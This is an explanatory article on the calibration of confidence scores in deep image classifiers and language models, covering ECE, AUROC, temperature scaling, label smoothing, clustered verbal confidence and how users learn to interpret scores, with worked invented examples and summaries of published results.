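# The shapes of real AI calibration curves and how hard they are for users to learn

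## What is a calibration curve, and what does a user have to learn from it?

Many AI systems give a confidence score with an answer, which is a stated probability that the answer is right. A calibration curve plots how often answers are right at each score. Suppose an assistant marks many of its answers "95%". If 95 in every 100 of them are right, a user can take the score at face value. If only 85 are right, a user who trusts the score expects 5 errors and gets 15. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found a gap of this size. They asked six language models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and popular misconceptions, and had them give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other score, and 85% of those answers were right.

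A system has perfect calibration when, for every score p, a share p of the answers with that score is right:

P(right | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this condition exactly, because a score on a continuous scale hardly ever takes the same value twice. Researchers therefore group neighbouring scores before comparing them with outcomes, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) explains.

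### From checked answers to a curve

Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure. It starts from a batch of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. The researcher cuts the confidence scale into intervals, called bins, and sorts the answers into them by score. Each bin then yields a mean confidence and an accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Here is an invented assistant with 200 checked answers:

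| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 10 | 55% | 6 | 60% | −5 points |
| 60–69% | 10 | 65% | 6 | 60% | +5 points |
| 70–79% | 20 | 75% | 14 | 70% | +5 points |
| 80–89% | 40 | 85% | 30 | 75% | +10 points |
| 90–100% | 120 | 95% | 102 | 85% | +10 points |

The calibration curve joins five points, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration were perfect, all five would lie on the diagonal. Four lie below it, where confidence exceeds accuracy (overconfidence), and the point for the 50s lies above it (underconfidence).

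Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the curve into one number. It averages the size of the gap over the bins and weights each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. For the table, the formula gives (10×5 + 10×5 + 20×5 + 40×10 + 120×10) / 200 = 9 percentage points, usually written as 0.09 in papers.

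ECE ignores whether each gap is positive or negative, so it would also be 9 points for an assistant that was underconfident by 9 points in every bin. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a signed measure, overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all the answers. The invented assistant has a mean confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 79%, so its overconfidence is 8.5 points. Real figures can be similar. Across 11 language models and six sets of questions, the paper found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the signed measure, which is why it is half a point below the ECE here.

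ECE also depends on how the researcher divides the confidence scale into bins. Merging the two lowest bins in the table gives one bin of 20 answers with a mean confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%. Its gap is zero, and the ECE falls to 8.5 points, though no answer or score has changed. Binning varies a good deal between papers, so small differences in their ECE mean little. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of answers in each, while Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1.

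### Why the counts matter as much as the curve

A second invented assistant has the same accuracy at each of the same five confidence levels, so its curve is identical. Its 200 answers are distributed differently, with 100 in the 50s, 40 in the 60s and 20 in each of the three higher bins. Its mean confidence is 66% and its accuracy 65%. Its overconfidence is therefore 1 point, compared with 8.5 for the first assistant, and its ECE is 6 points, compared with 9. Users would have different experiences with the two assistants, which the curves alone don't show. The first assistant's confidence scores are too high 19 times in 20, while half of the second's are too high and the other half are slightly too low.

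The number of answers in each bin also determines how far to trust its point on the curve. With 10 answers in a bin, one more right answer raises the accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 15 points. With 120 answers, the standard error is about 3 points. The flat stretch at the left of the invented curve, 60% and then 60% again, could easily be due to chance. Minderer and colleagues print the distribution of scores above each curve. This is worth looking for in any paper on language models, because their stated confidence clusters on a few high values and leaves most bins sparse or empty.

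### A calibrated score can still be useless

Calibration is whether stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Discrimination, a separate property, is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half a win (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so a score that never varies gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

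Of the 200 answers in the table, 158 are right and 42 are wrong, which makes 6,636 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If all answers in a bin share one score, the right answer has the higher confidence in 3,004 pairs and the two tie in 2,268. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (3,004 + 1,134) / 6,636, or 0.62. Confidence therefore only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, in large part because so many pairs tie.

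Two examples show that a system can have a good ECE and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. One system attaches 80% to every answer and is right on 80 of 100. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its scores don't help a user tell which 20 answers are wrong. *Beyond ECE* (2026) uses a flat score of this kind to prove that a completely uninformative system can have an ECE of zero. Another system is also right on 80 of 100, but it attaches 95% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one. Its ECE is 21 points, mostly because of the 20 wrong answers at 85%, but its AUROC is 1. A user who had learned that 95% meant right and 85% meant wrong would never accept a wrong answer from it.

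Scores close to the flat case occur in practice. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* describes tests on X-rays of children's wrists in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Its mean confidence was 90.0 for both the images it classified correctly and those it misclassified. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones do better on ordinary questions. GPT-5.2, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.88 in Dai and Wang's tests.

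A user can learn to correct for poor calibration. If the correction keeps the scores in the same order, it leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC measures only how well that order separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who learns to read "95%" as 85% can better decide when an answer needs checking, but is no better at telling which of two answers marked "95%" is wrong.

### Where the number comes from

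In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, the score is part of the computation that picks the answer. The last layer produces a raw value z for each class, and a function called softmax turns these values into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raw values of 3, 1 and 0 for three classes become roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence score.

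At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a word or a piece of one, so its answer has a token probability. For a multiple-choice question, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the answer position and divides each by their sum. This method suits short answers without preceding reasoning. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer should be C, that text biases the final probability of the token C, making it a poor guide to how uncertain the question was.

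Stated confidence is a number that the model generates as part of its reply because the prompt asks for one. It is only loosely related to the token probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that token probabilities of the answer explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence. The two scores therefore need separate calibration curves, even for the same model and the same questions. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) refuse to print stated confidence in the same table as a probability that a model computes over a fixed set of verdicts, arguing that the two estimate different things.

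Users of chat assistants usually see stated confidence, if they see any number. They rarely see token probabilities, and developers now often can't get these from the strongest models either. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request token log-probabilities when the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Do Rosario and Atef encountered this limit when they wanted to compare Astra's probabilities with those of a cheaper model. People see classifier scores mainly in specialised software. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named two essential things a chest X-ray tool should display, the confidence level of each finding and a map of the suspicious areas, although one radiologist cared "only a little" about the confidence level.

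### The user as a learner

Whatever its source, the score helps a user only through how the user interprets it. Suppose a user of the first invented assistant wants to check every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. A user who takes the scores at face value checks the 40 answers scored below 80% and catches 14 errors. A user who knows the curve also checks the 40 answers scored in the 80s, since only 75% of those are right, and so catches 24 of the 42 errors. Learning the curve lets the user catch 10 more errors but requires twice as much checking.

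Psychologists have long studied this kind of learning, which they call cue probability learning. A person sees a cue, a signal that predicts an outcome imperfectly, guesses the outcome (called the criterion), and then learns what it was. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist in Manhattan who repeatedly guesses the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and the buildings nearby, while a guide reveals the true height after each guess. For the user of an AI system, the main cue is the confidence score, and the criterion is whether the answer is right. The user can also draw on other cues, such as the topic or their own knowledge, but the score is the one that comes with every answer.

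Users receive outcome feedback, meaning they learn whether each answer they check is right or wrong. They have to estimate a rate, such as 85% correct, from many answers.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, turned this situation into an experiment with 200 people. On each of 50 trials a participant watched moving coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and with what confidence, and judged the AI correct or wrong. Feedback followed at once. The colours were in fact equally numerous, so the confidence score was the only useful cue. To describe what a participant believes at a given moment, Li and Steyvers use a straight line on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1−p)):

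log-odds(perceived accuracy) = b + w × log-odds(reported confidence)

The intercept b is general trust in the AI, and the slope w is sensitivity to its confidence. A person who takes every score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants began with average values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A user with those values treats a reported 95% as about 93% and a reported 50% as about 65%.

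After each trial the model computes a prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the perceived accuracy. It adds the error times a learning rate to b, and the error times a learning rate times the log-odds of the reported confidence to w. If a user starts by taking the reported confidence at face value and both learning rates are 0.1, one wrong answer marked "95%" lowers the perceived accuracy of such answers from 95% to about 88%, while one right answer raises it by only 0.2 points. Over many trials, the rare large drops and frequent small rises balance when the perceived accuracy is near the true rate, which is 85% in the opening case.

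How hard a calibration curve is to learn depends on its shape, because people learn some relations far more easily than others. Users start out expecting accuracy to rise with confidence. That is already the right direction for a rising curve, but to learn a falling one, their w has to pass through zero and become negative. The equation of Li and Steyvers can only produce curves that rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat, so no choice of b and w fits an AI whose accuracy rises up to a confidence of 80% and drops above it. A user of such an AI would have to remember separate corrections for different parts of the scale.

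The offset from the diagonal is easiest to correct when it is the same at every score, because the user then needs only one rule. In the invented table the offset varies, so subtracting ten points is correct for scores in the 80s and 90s but turns a score of 55% into 45%, when the true rate is 60%.

How often an assistant gives each score determines how much practice a user gets on each part of the curve. The first assistant gives 60% of its answers scores in the 90s and only 5% scores in the 50s. After checking fifty answers, its user will have seen about thirty scores in the 90s and two or three in the 50s. That user may know very well how often answers scored 95% are correct, but have no idea how often answers scored 55% are.

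This learning assumes that the calibration curve stays the same. If a user has learned to read "95%" as 85%, and a new version of the assistant is right on 95 of 100 answers marked "95%", the user will trust those answers too little until they have seen enough outcomes to correct their estimate.

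## How do the confidence scores of deep classifiers depart from their accuracy?

Deep classifiers have had a reputation for overconfidence for nearly a decade. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet-5, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, with the newer ResNet-110, a 110-layer residual network in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. Both sorted small photographs into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset.

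ResNet-110 had a lower error rate than LeNet-5 (27.8% against 44.9%) but a higher ECE (16.5 percentage points against 4.9). LeNet-5's calibration curve ran close to the diagonal, while ResNet-110's lay below it. If ResNet-110 was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 88.7%. Someone who took its scores at face value would then have expected about 1,130 errors on the 10,000 test images, but it made 2,783.

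Guo and colleagues showed the distribution of scores in a histogram but didn't report what share fell in the highest bins. The mean score was 88.7%, and no score can exceed 100%, so at least 43% of the scores must have been above 80%.

Guo and colleagues found the same problem across several networks, in classifiers of news articles and film reviews as well as images. ECE was typically between 4 and 10 points. It was below 1 point on only two datasets, house numbers and Reuters news, where the classifiers made errors less than 3% of the time, which left little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy.

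### Why confidence kept rising

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the log loss, which for one example is

loss = −log(probability given to the true class)

With unlimited data, the log loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. But real training sets are limited, and a large network can learn to classify nearly every training example correctly. After that, training reduces the loss mainly by raising the network's confidence in answers that are already right. Raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on an example from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. The network also becomes more confident on new images, where it still makes mistakes. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 2.3 at 90% confidence and at least 4.6 at 99%.

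Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a variant of ResNet-110. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the training step size to a tenth, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images fell immediately. For the rest of the training, the probabilities got worse, as measured by test log loss, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, found the same effect in a network with a single hidden layer, trained to read handwritten digits. Its ECE began to rise after 20 epochs, though its test error kept falling.

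Guo and colleagues then varied four features of the networks but did not claim to have established causes. They changed the depth of residual networks while keeping 64 filters per layer, and the width while keeping 14 layers. More depth or width tended to reduce the error rate but raised the ECE substantially, and even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalization, which keeps a network's internal signals in a stable range during training, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its ECE, at both high and low learning rates.

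Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the opposite effect. Large weights tend to produce large raw values in the last layer, which softmax turns into probabilities near 0 and 1. In a 110-layer network, ECE kept falling as the penalty grew well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. Developers who chose the penalty for accuracy alone would therefore have set it too low for good calibration. They had also been using weaker penalties over time, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones.

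### What a single temperature can correct

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction removed most of the error. Temperature scaling divides every raw value z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature (T) above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Raw values of 3, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 84% at T = 1, 63% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.5. The largest value stays the largest, so the answer and the accuracy don't change. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples the network hasn't trained on.

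These are some of the results from 2017, with ECE in percentage points:

| Network | Images | Error rate | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-100 | 26.5% | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 22.6% | 6.3 | 2.0 |
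| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5 | 1.9 |

More flexible corrections did no better on most image datasets. Vector scaling fits a separate factor for each class, but the factors came out nearly equal. Matrix scaling, which has thousands of parameters or more when there are many classes, overfitted the small set of held-out images and raised ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5 points. These networks' calibration errors therefore had a simple shape that roughly followed one rule across the whole confidence scale.

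That shape is easiest to see with two classes, where temperature scaling has a short form on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(corrected confidence) = log-odds(reported confidence) / T

This is the line that Li and Steyvers use for a user's beliefs, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/T. It leaves a score of 50% unchanged and moves every higher score in the same direction. One temperature can therefore remove overconfidence or underconfidence that affects the whole range in this way. It can't correct a curve that is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 95%, because any T that lowers the 95% also lowers the 60%. It also can't correct a curve on which accuracy falls as confidence rises.

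Temperature scaling also cannot correct a constant shift in log-odds. Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, can, because it fits an intercept as well as a slope. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also describes cases where overconfidence differs between classes or kinds of input. Using a separate temperature for each can then help, but this needs more labelled data and may overfit.

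Labels set another limit, because people do not always agree on them. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) examines examples that many people have labelled. On photographs from CIFAR-10, the temperature that suited the full spread of human labels was 1.26 to 1.32 times the one fitted to a single label per image. Using the single-label temperature accounted for at most about 3% of the squared error of the probabilities on those photographs. The share was about 17% for a language classifier that judged how pairs of sentences relate, a task on which people disagree more.

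### Newer networks and underconfidence

By 2021 the link between accuracy and overconfidence had weakened. Minderer and colleagues tested newer classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were among the most accurate and best calibrated. One with an error rate of 19.4% had an ECE of 1.0 point, and a larger one with an error rate of 11.8% had an ECE of 1.7 points. The residual and dense networks of 2017 had error rates above 22% on ImageNet and ECEs of 5.5 and 6.3 points.

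The earlier finding partly held, since larger networks within most families were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones. But neither size nor the amount of pretraining (initial training on a large general dataset) could explain the differences between families. For one residual network, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85 points whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered more. Most of the networks remained slightly overconfident.

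Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite error in three later networks, which were right more often on ImageNet than their scores implied. The networks were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas borrowed from transformers, and two transformers, BEiT and EVA. All three are vision foundation models, networks with broad pretraining that developers adapt to many tasks. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older Vision Transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%.

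ConvNeXt's error was large but easy to correct. Temperature scaling cut its ECE to 1.6 points, lower than the 2.1 points the Vision Transformer reached. It did little for another older network, the Swin Transformer. Two more flexible methods, isotonic regression and splines, beat temperature scaling on all six networks, so a single temperature had left some correctable error. Guo and colleagues had found isotonic regression worse than temperature scaling on most image datasets, but they fitted it to each class separately, whereas Hekler and colleagues used a version that pools all classes.

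Hekler and colleagues do not establish what causes the underconfidence. Their networks differ in architecture, pretraining data and training methods, and with only one version of each network, the effects of these differences can't be separated. One likely cause is label smoothing, a training method that takes part of the 100% target for the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes, including the true one. With 10% smoothing and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 90.01%. A confidence of 98% then incurs a higher loss than one of 90%, even if the network is right on 98 of 100 such images.

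Minderer and colleagues had already observed this effect. The one clearly underconfident family in their study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was also the only one trained with label smoothing. When they trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing, more smoothing lowered its confidence. After temperature scaling, the version trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE, so smoothing had shifted confidence without improving the underlying calibration. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), label smoothing is now standard in most deep learning software.

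Medical studies from 2026 confirm that underconfidence is common. They also make a purely architectural explanation unlikely, because the underconfident classifiers included residual and dense networks, types that Guo and colleagues had found overconfident. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) covers classifiers of brain tumours in MRI scans, all trained with label smoothing. The best temperature on validation data was between 0.58 and 0.68 for every classifier, so the scores were too low. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports mild underconfidence on brain scans for both a Vision Transformer and ResNet-50. An average temperature of 0.62 reduced the ECE from 6.6 to 2.0 points for the Vision Transformer and from 7.2 to 1.6 points for ResNet-50. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class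 Imbalance* (2026), three classifiers of cervical cells, including DenseNet121, also needed temperatures below 1.

A temperature below 1 is risky if the validation images are easier than the images the classifier is later used on. The tumour classifiers were right on 98–99% of their validation scans, and the fitted temperatures made them too confident on a harder test set. The chest X-ray classifiers in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) also became more confident in their wrong answers on images from a different collection.

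In models that match images with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, underconfidence can have a much simpler cause. These models compute a similarity between −1 and 1 for each pair of an image and a class name. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that applying softmax to the raw similarities gives nearly uniform probabilities. With 1,000 classes, even a similarity of 1 for one class and −1 for all the others yields a confidence of only 0.7%. Dividing the similarities by a small fixed temperature can restore a usable scale. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy.

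Other recent work disputes that foundation models are generally underconfident. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on satellite and aerial photographs. They left each encoder unchanged and trained only a final layer to classify its output. On clear images, the average ECE was 3.4 points for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 3.8 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. An encoder with random filters had an ECE of 3.9 points, though it was about 10 points less accurate. On degraded images, almost every encoder was overconfident. Another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, on forecasting rather than classification, found no systematic overconfidence or underconfidence in five foundation models for time series.

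Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, used the same approach with large Vision Transformers on eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. The kind of pretraining did matter here. A model pretrained to predict labels on general photographs usually had a higher calibration error than models pretrained on unlabeled images. Temperature scaling didn't consistently close these gaps, and the models that were worse calibrated generally remained so afterward.

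Users therefore can no longer assume that a deep classifier's scores err in a particular direction. Networks trained hard on 100% targets tend to be overconfident, and those trained on softened targets tend to be underconfident, at least on images like the ones they trained on. A user who has learned to discount ResNet-110's high scores would underestimate ConvNeXt's accuracy even more by discounting its scores too.

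### How much of the curve comes from the bins

The low end of a classifier's curve is usually based on very few answers. The score is the highest class probability, so it can't be below 50% with two classes or 10% with ten. In an example in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the low-confidence bins hold very few samples and the lowest two hold none. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), most scores of modern classifiers fall into the last few bins, so these bins almost entirely determine the ECE.

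A curve can therefore look alarming even when its ECE is tiny. Guo and colleagues tested a 152-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers. Its ECE was 0.44 points, but in its worst bin confidence and accuracy differed by 19.4 points. ECE weights each bin by its share of the images, so that bin can have held at most 2.3% of them, or about 590 of 26,032. A plotted curve shows that bin as a point that looks as important as one based on 20,000 images.

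The number of bins can bias ECE in either direction. Wide bins hide miscalibration, as merging the two lowest bins did for the first invented assistant. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from chance, binning can only lower the apparent calibration error. Narrow bins add noise, which raises ECE because chance gaps in either direction count as error. Minderer and colleagues had 40,000 ImageNet images in 100 bins, or 400 per bin. In a bin of that size with a true accuracy of 90%, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 1.2 points. Some of the 1.0 and 1.7 points measured for the Vision Transformers must therefore be due to chance.

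This noise is smaller for more accurate classifiers, because a rate near 100% varies less from sample to sample than a rate near 50%. It can therefore create or reverse a trend between accuracy and ECE. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for a set of residual networks after temperature scaling. The points lay close to a straight line, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks had higher or lower ECE.

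The number of bins affects large gaps much less, and it can't explain a gap of 9 or 16 points. Hekler and colleagues repeated their analysis with 25 and 50 bins instead of 15, and the newer networks were still underconfident. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies classifiers that label every pixel of an image, reports only small changes in ECE for most methods between 20 and 50 bins. A related measure changed more because it gives every non-empty bin the same weight, however few pixels the bin contains.

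When every bin holds the same number of answers, each point on the curve is based on the same amount of data, but the curve shows less detail where scores are rare. With 15 such bins, each holds 6.7% of the answers. If only 5% of a classifier's scores are below 50%, they all fall into the lowest bin and are plotted as a single point, so the curve can't show whether accuracy rises, falls or stays flat across the lower half of the scale.

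## What confidence do language models state, and how often are they right?

Language models usually state their confidence as a high, round number. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) made the first broad measurement in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They gave five models eight sets of questions, from school arithmetic to professional law, and asked for a confidence score with each answer. Most scores were multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

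The answers were right much less often than that. These are averages over the eight sets, with ECE in percentage points:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.1 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 43.6 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 had about a third of GPT-3's calibration error, but its confidence scores still only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Some of the improvement came from more accurate answers rather than better confidence scores. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step on school mathematics, it got 93.6% of the questions right and gave a confidence of 100% every time. Its calibration error (ECE) was therefore 6.4 points, the same as its error rate.

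Agreement among GPT-3.5's repeated answers predicted its errors much better than its stated confidence did. On the same mathematics questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. When Xiong and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence score, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

### Clustering in newer models

Dai and Wang measured the clustering in detail on their six newer models, with 3,136 questions in all. The table gives averages over their three sets of questions:

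| Model | Most common score | Share of replies with that score | Share with one of the top three scores | Accuracy at the most common score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% | 0.79 |
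| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% | 0.74 |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible scores. Dai and Wang also report the entropy of the scores, a measure of spread that is 0 if every reply has the same score and 6.66 bits if all 101 scores are equally common. The entropy ranges from 0.95 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.88 bits for Llama 4 Maverick.

Several of these figures are inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 78% of all its answers and on 79% of those it scored 100, so about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones must have been scored 100. Even if its other scores separated right from wrong perfectly, its AUROC could be at most about 0.6, but the paper reports 0.79. The reported entropy is also too low, because sorting Gemini's replies into just three groups, with shares of 68.4%, 23.7% and 7.9%, already gives 1.16 bits.

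The results for the separate question sets raise further doubts. For every model, the gap between the most common score and its accuracy is exactly four points larger on mathematics than on general knowledge, and exactly four points larger on misconceptions than on mathematics. Real measurements are unlikely to be this regular. GPT-5.2's 78% accuracy on school mathematics is also well below what GPT-4 achieved on the same benchmark in 2023. The exact values are therefore uncertain, including the 85% accuracy of GPT-5.2's answers marked "95". The clustering is better supported, because other researchers have found it with other questions.

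When Dai and Wang instead asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, ECE fell for all six models, including from 8 to 5 points for GPT-5.2 and from 15 to 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a model's confidence tracks correctness with how well it does the task. The ideal value is 1, and the new scale raised GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 gave worse results than one from 0 to 20.

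Finer steps can't explain the benefit of a scale from 0 to 20. That scale has 21 values, which match the 21 multiples of five between 0 and 100, and GPT-5.2 already chose multiples of five 94% of the time. If the benefit is real, the new scale must have changed which of these steps the models chose.

Raising the bottom of the scale had the opposite effect. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models still gave scores near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's scores covered only about 3% of the range, and metacognitive efficiency fell for every model.

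### Scores that hardly vary

Language models can state high confidence in almost every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on 524 trivia questions. Cacioli published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. On average, 91.7% of the confidence scores were 95 or higher. That share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across the models, which answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never gave a score below 50.

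Cacioli calls this a failure of validity rather than calibration. Knowing the calibration curve wouldn't help a user here, because correcting the scores would give nearly every answer the same new score.

Cacioli tested whether the scores were valid by adapting a check from personality testing, where psychologists look for signs of meaningless responding before they interpret a questionnaire. One rule rejects a model if more than 95% of its scores fall on the same side of 50. All seven models failed the check. But this rule would also reject the invented system that gives every right answer 95% and every wrong one 85%, even though that system's AUROC is 1. The scores themselves are better evidence, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 for the seven models. The little discrimination they showed came mostly from the minority of replies below the ceiling.

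The models did contain some information about their errors. Questions that more of the models got wrong tended to receive lower average confidence (rank correlation 0.50). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence performs close to chance.

Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. They may have stopped giving answers because the instructions were to classify their confidence in "the answer above". A similar scale worked in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, where Gemma 3 27B answered a trivia question and then rated its answer in a separate step. It used both ends of the scale, although it favoured the upper end, and had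 an ECE of 12 points and an AUROC of 0.71. Gemma 3 27B is at least three times the size of any model Cacioli tested, so the improvement could come from its size or from the separate step.

### Larger models on harder questions

The strongest models can give a wide range of confidence scores when the questions warrant it. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter concern facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The others test spatial reasoning, exact calculation and the recall of single words from well-known books. The researchers explained in the prompt that a score of 25 means a random guess among four options and 50 means a coin flip.

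The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random with a confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. The results for seven of the 15 models and for one human volunteer were:

| | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 |
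| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 6.7 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence scores, and its accuracy rose steadily with the score. It was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored nearly all its answers either close to 25 or between 80 and 100. Its calibration curve was almost flat, meaning its accuracy was about the same at high scores as at low ones.

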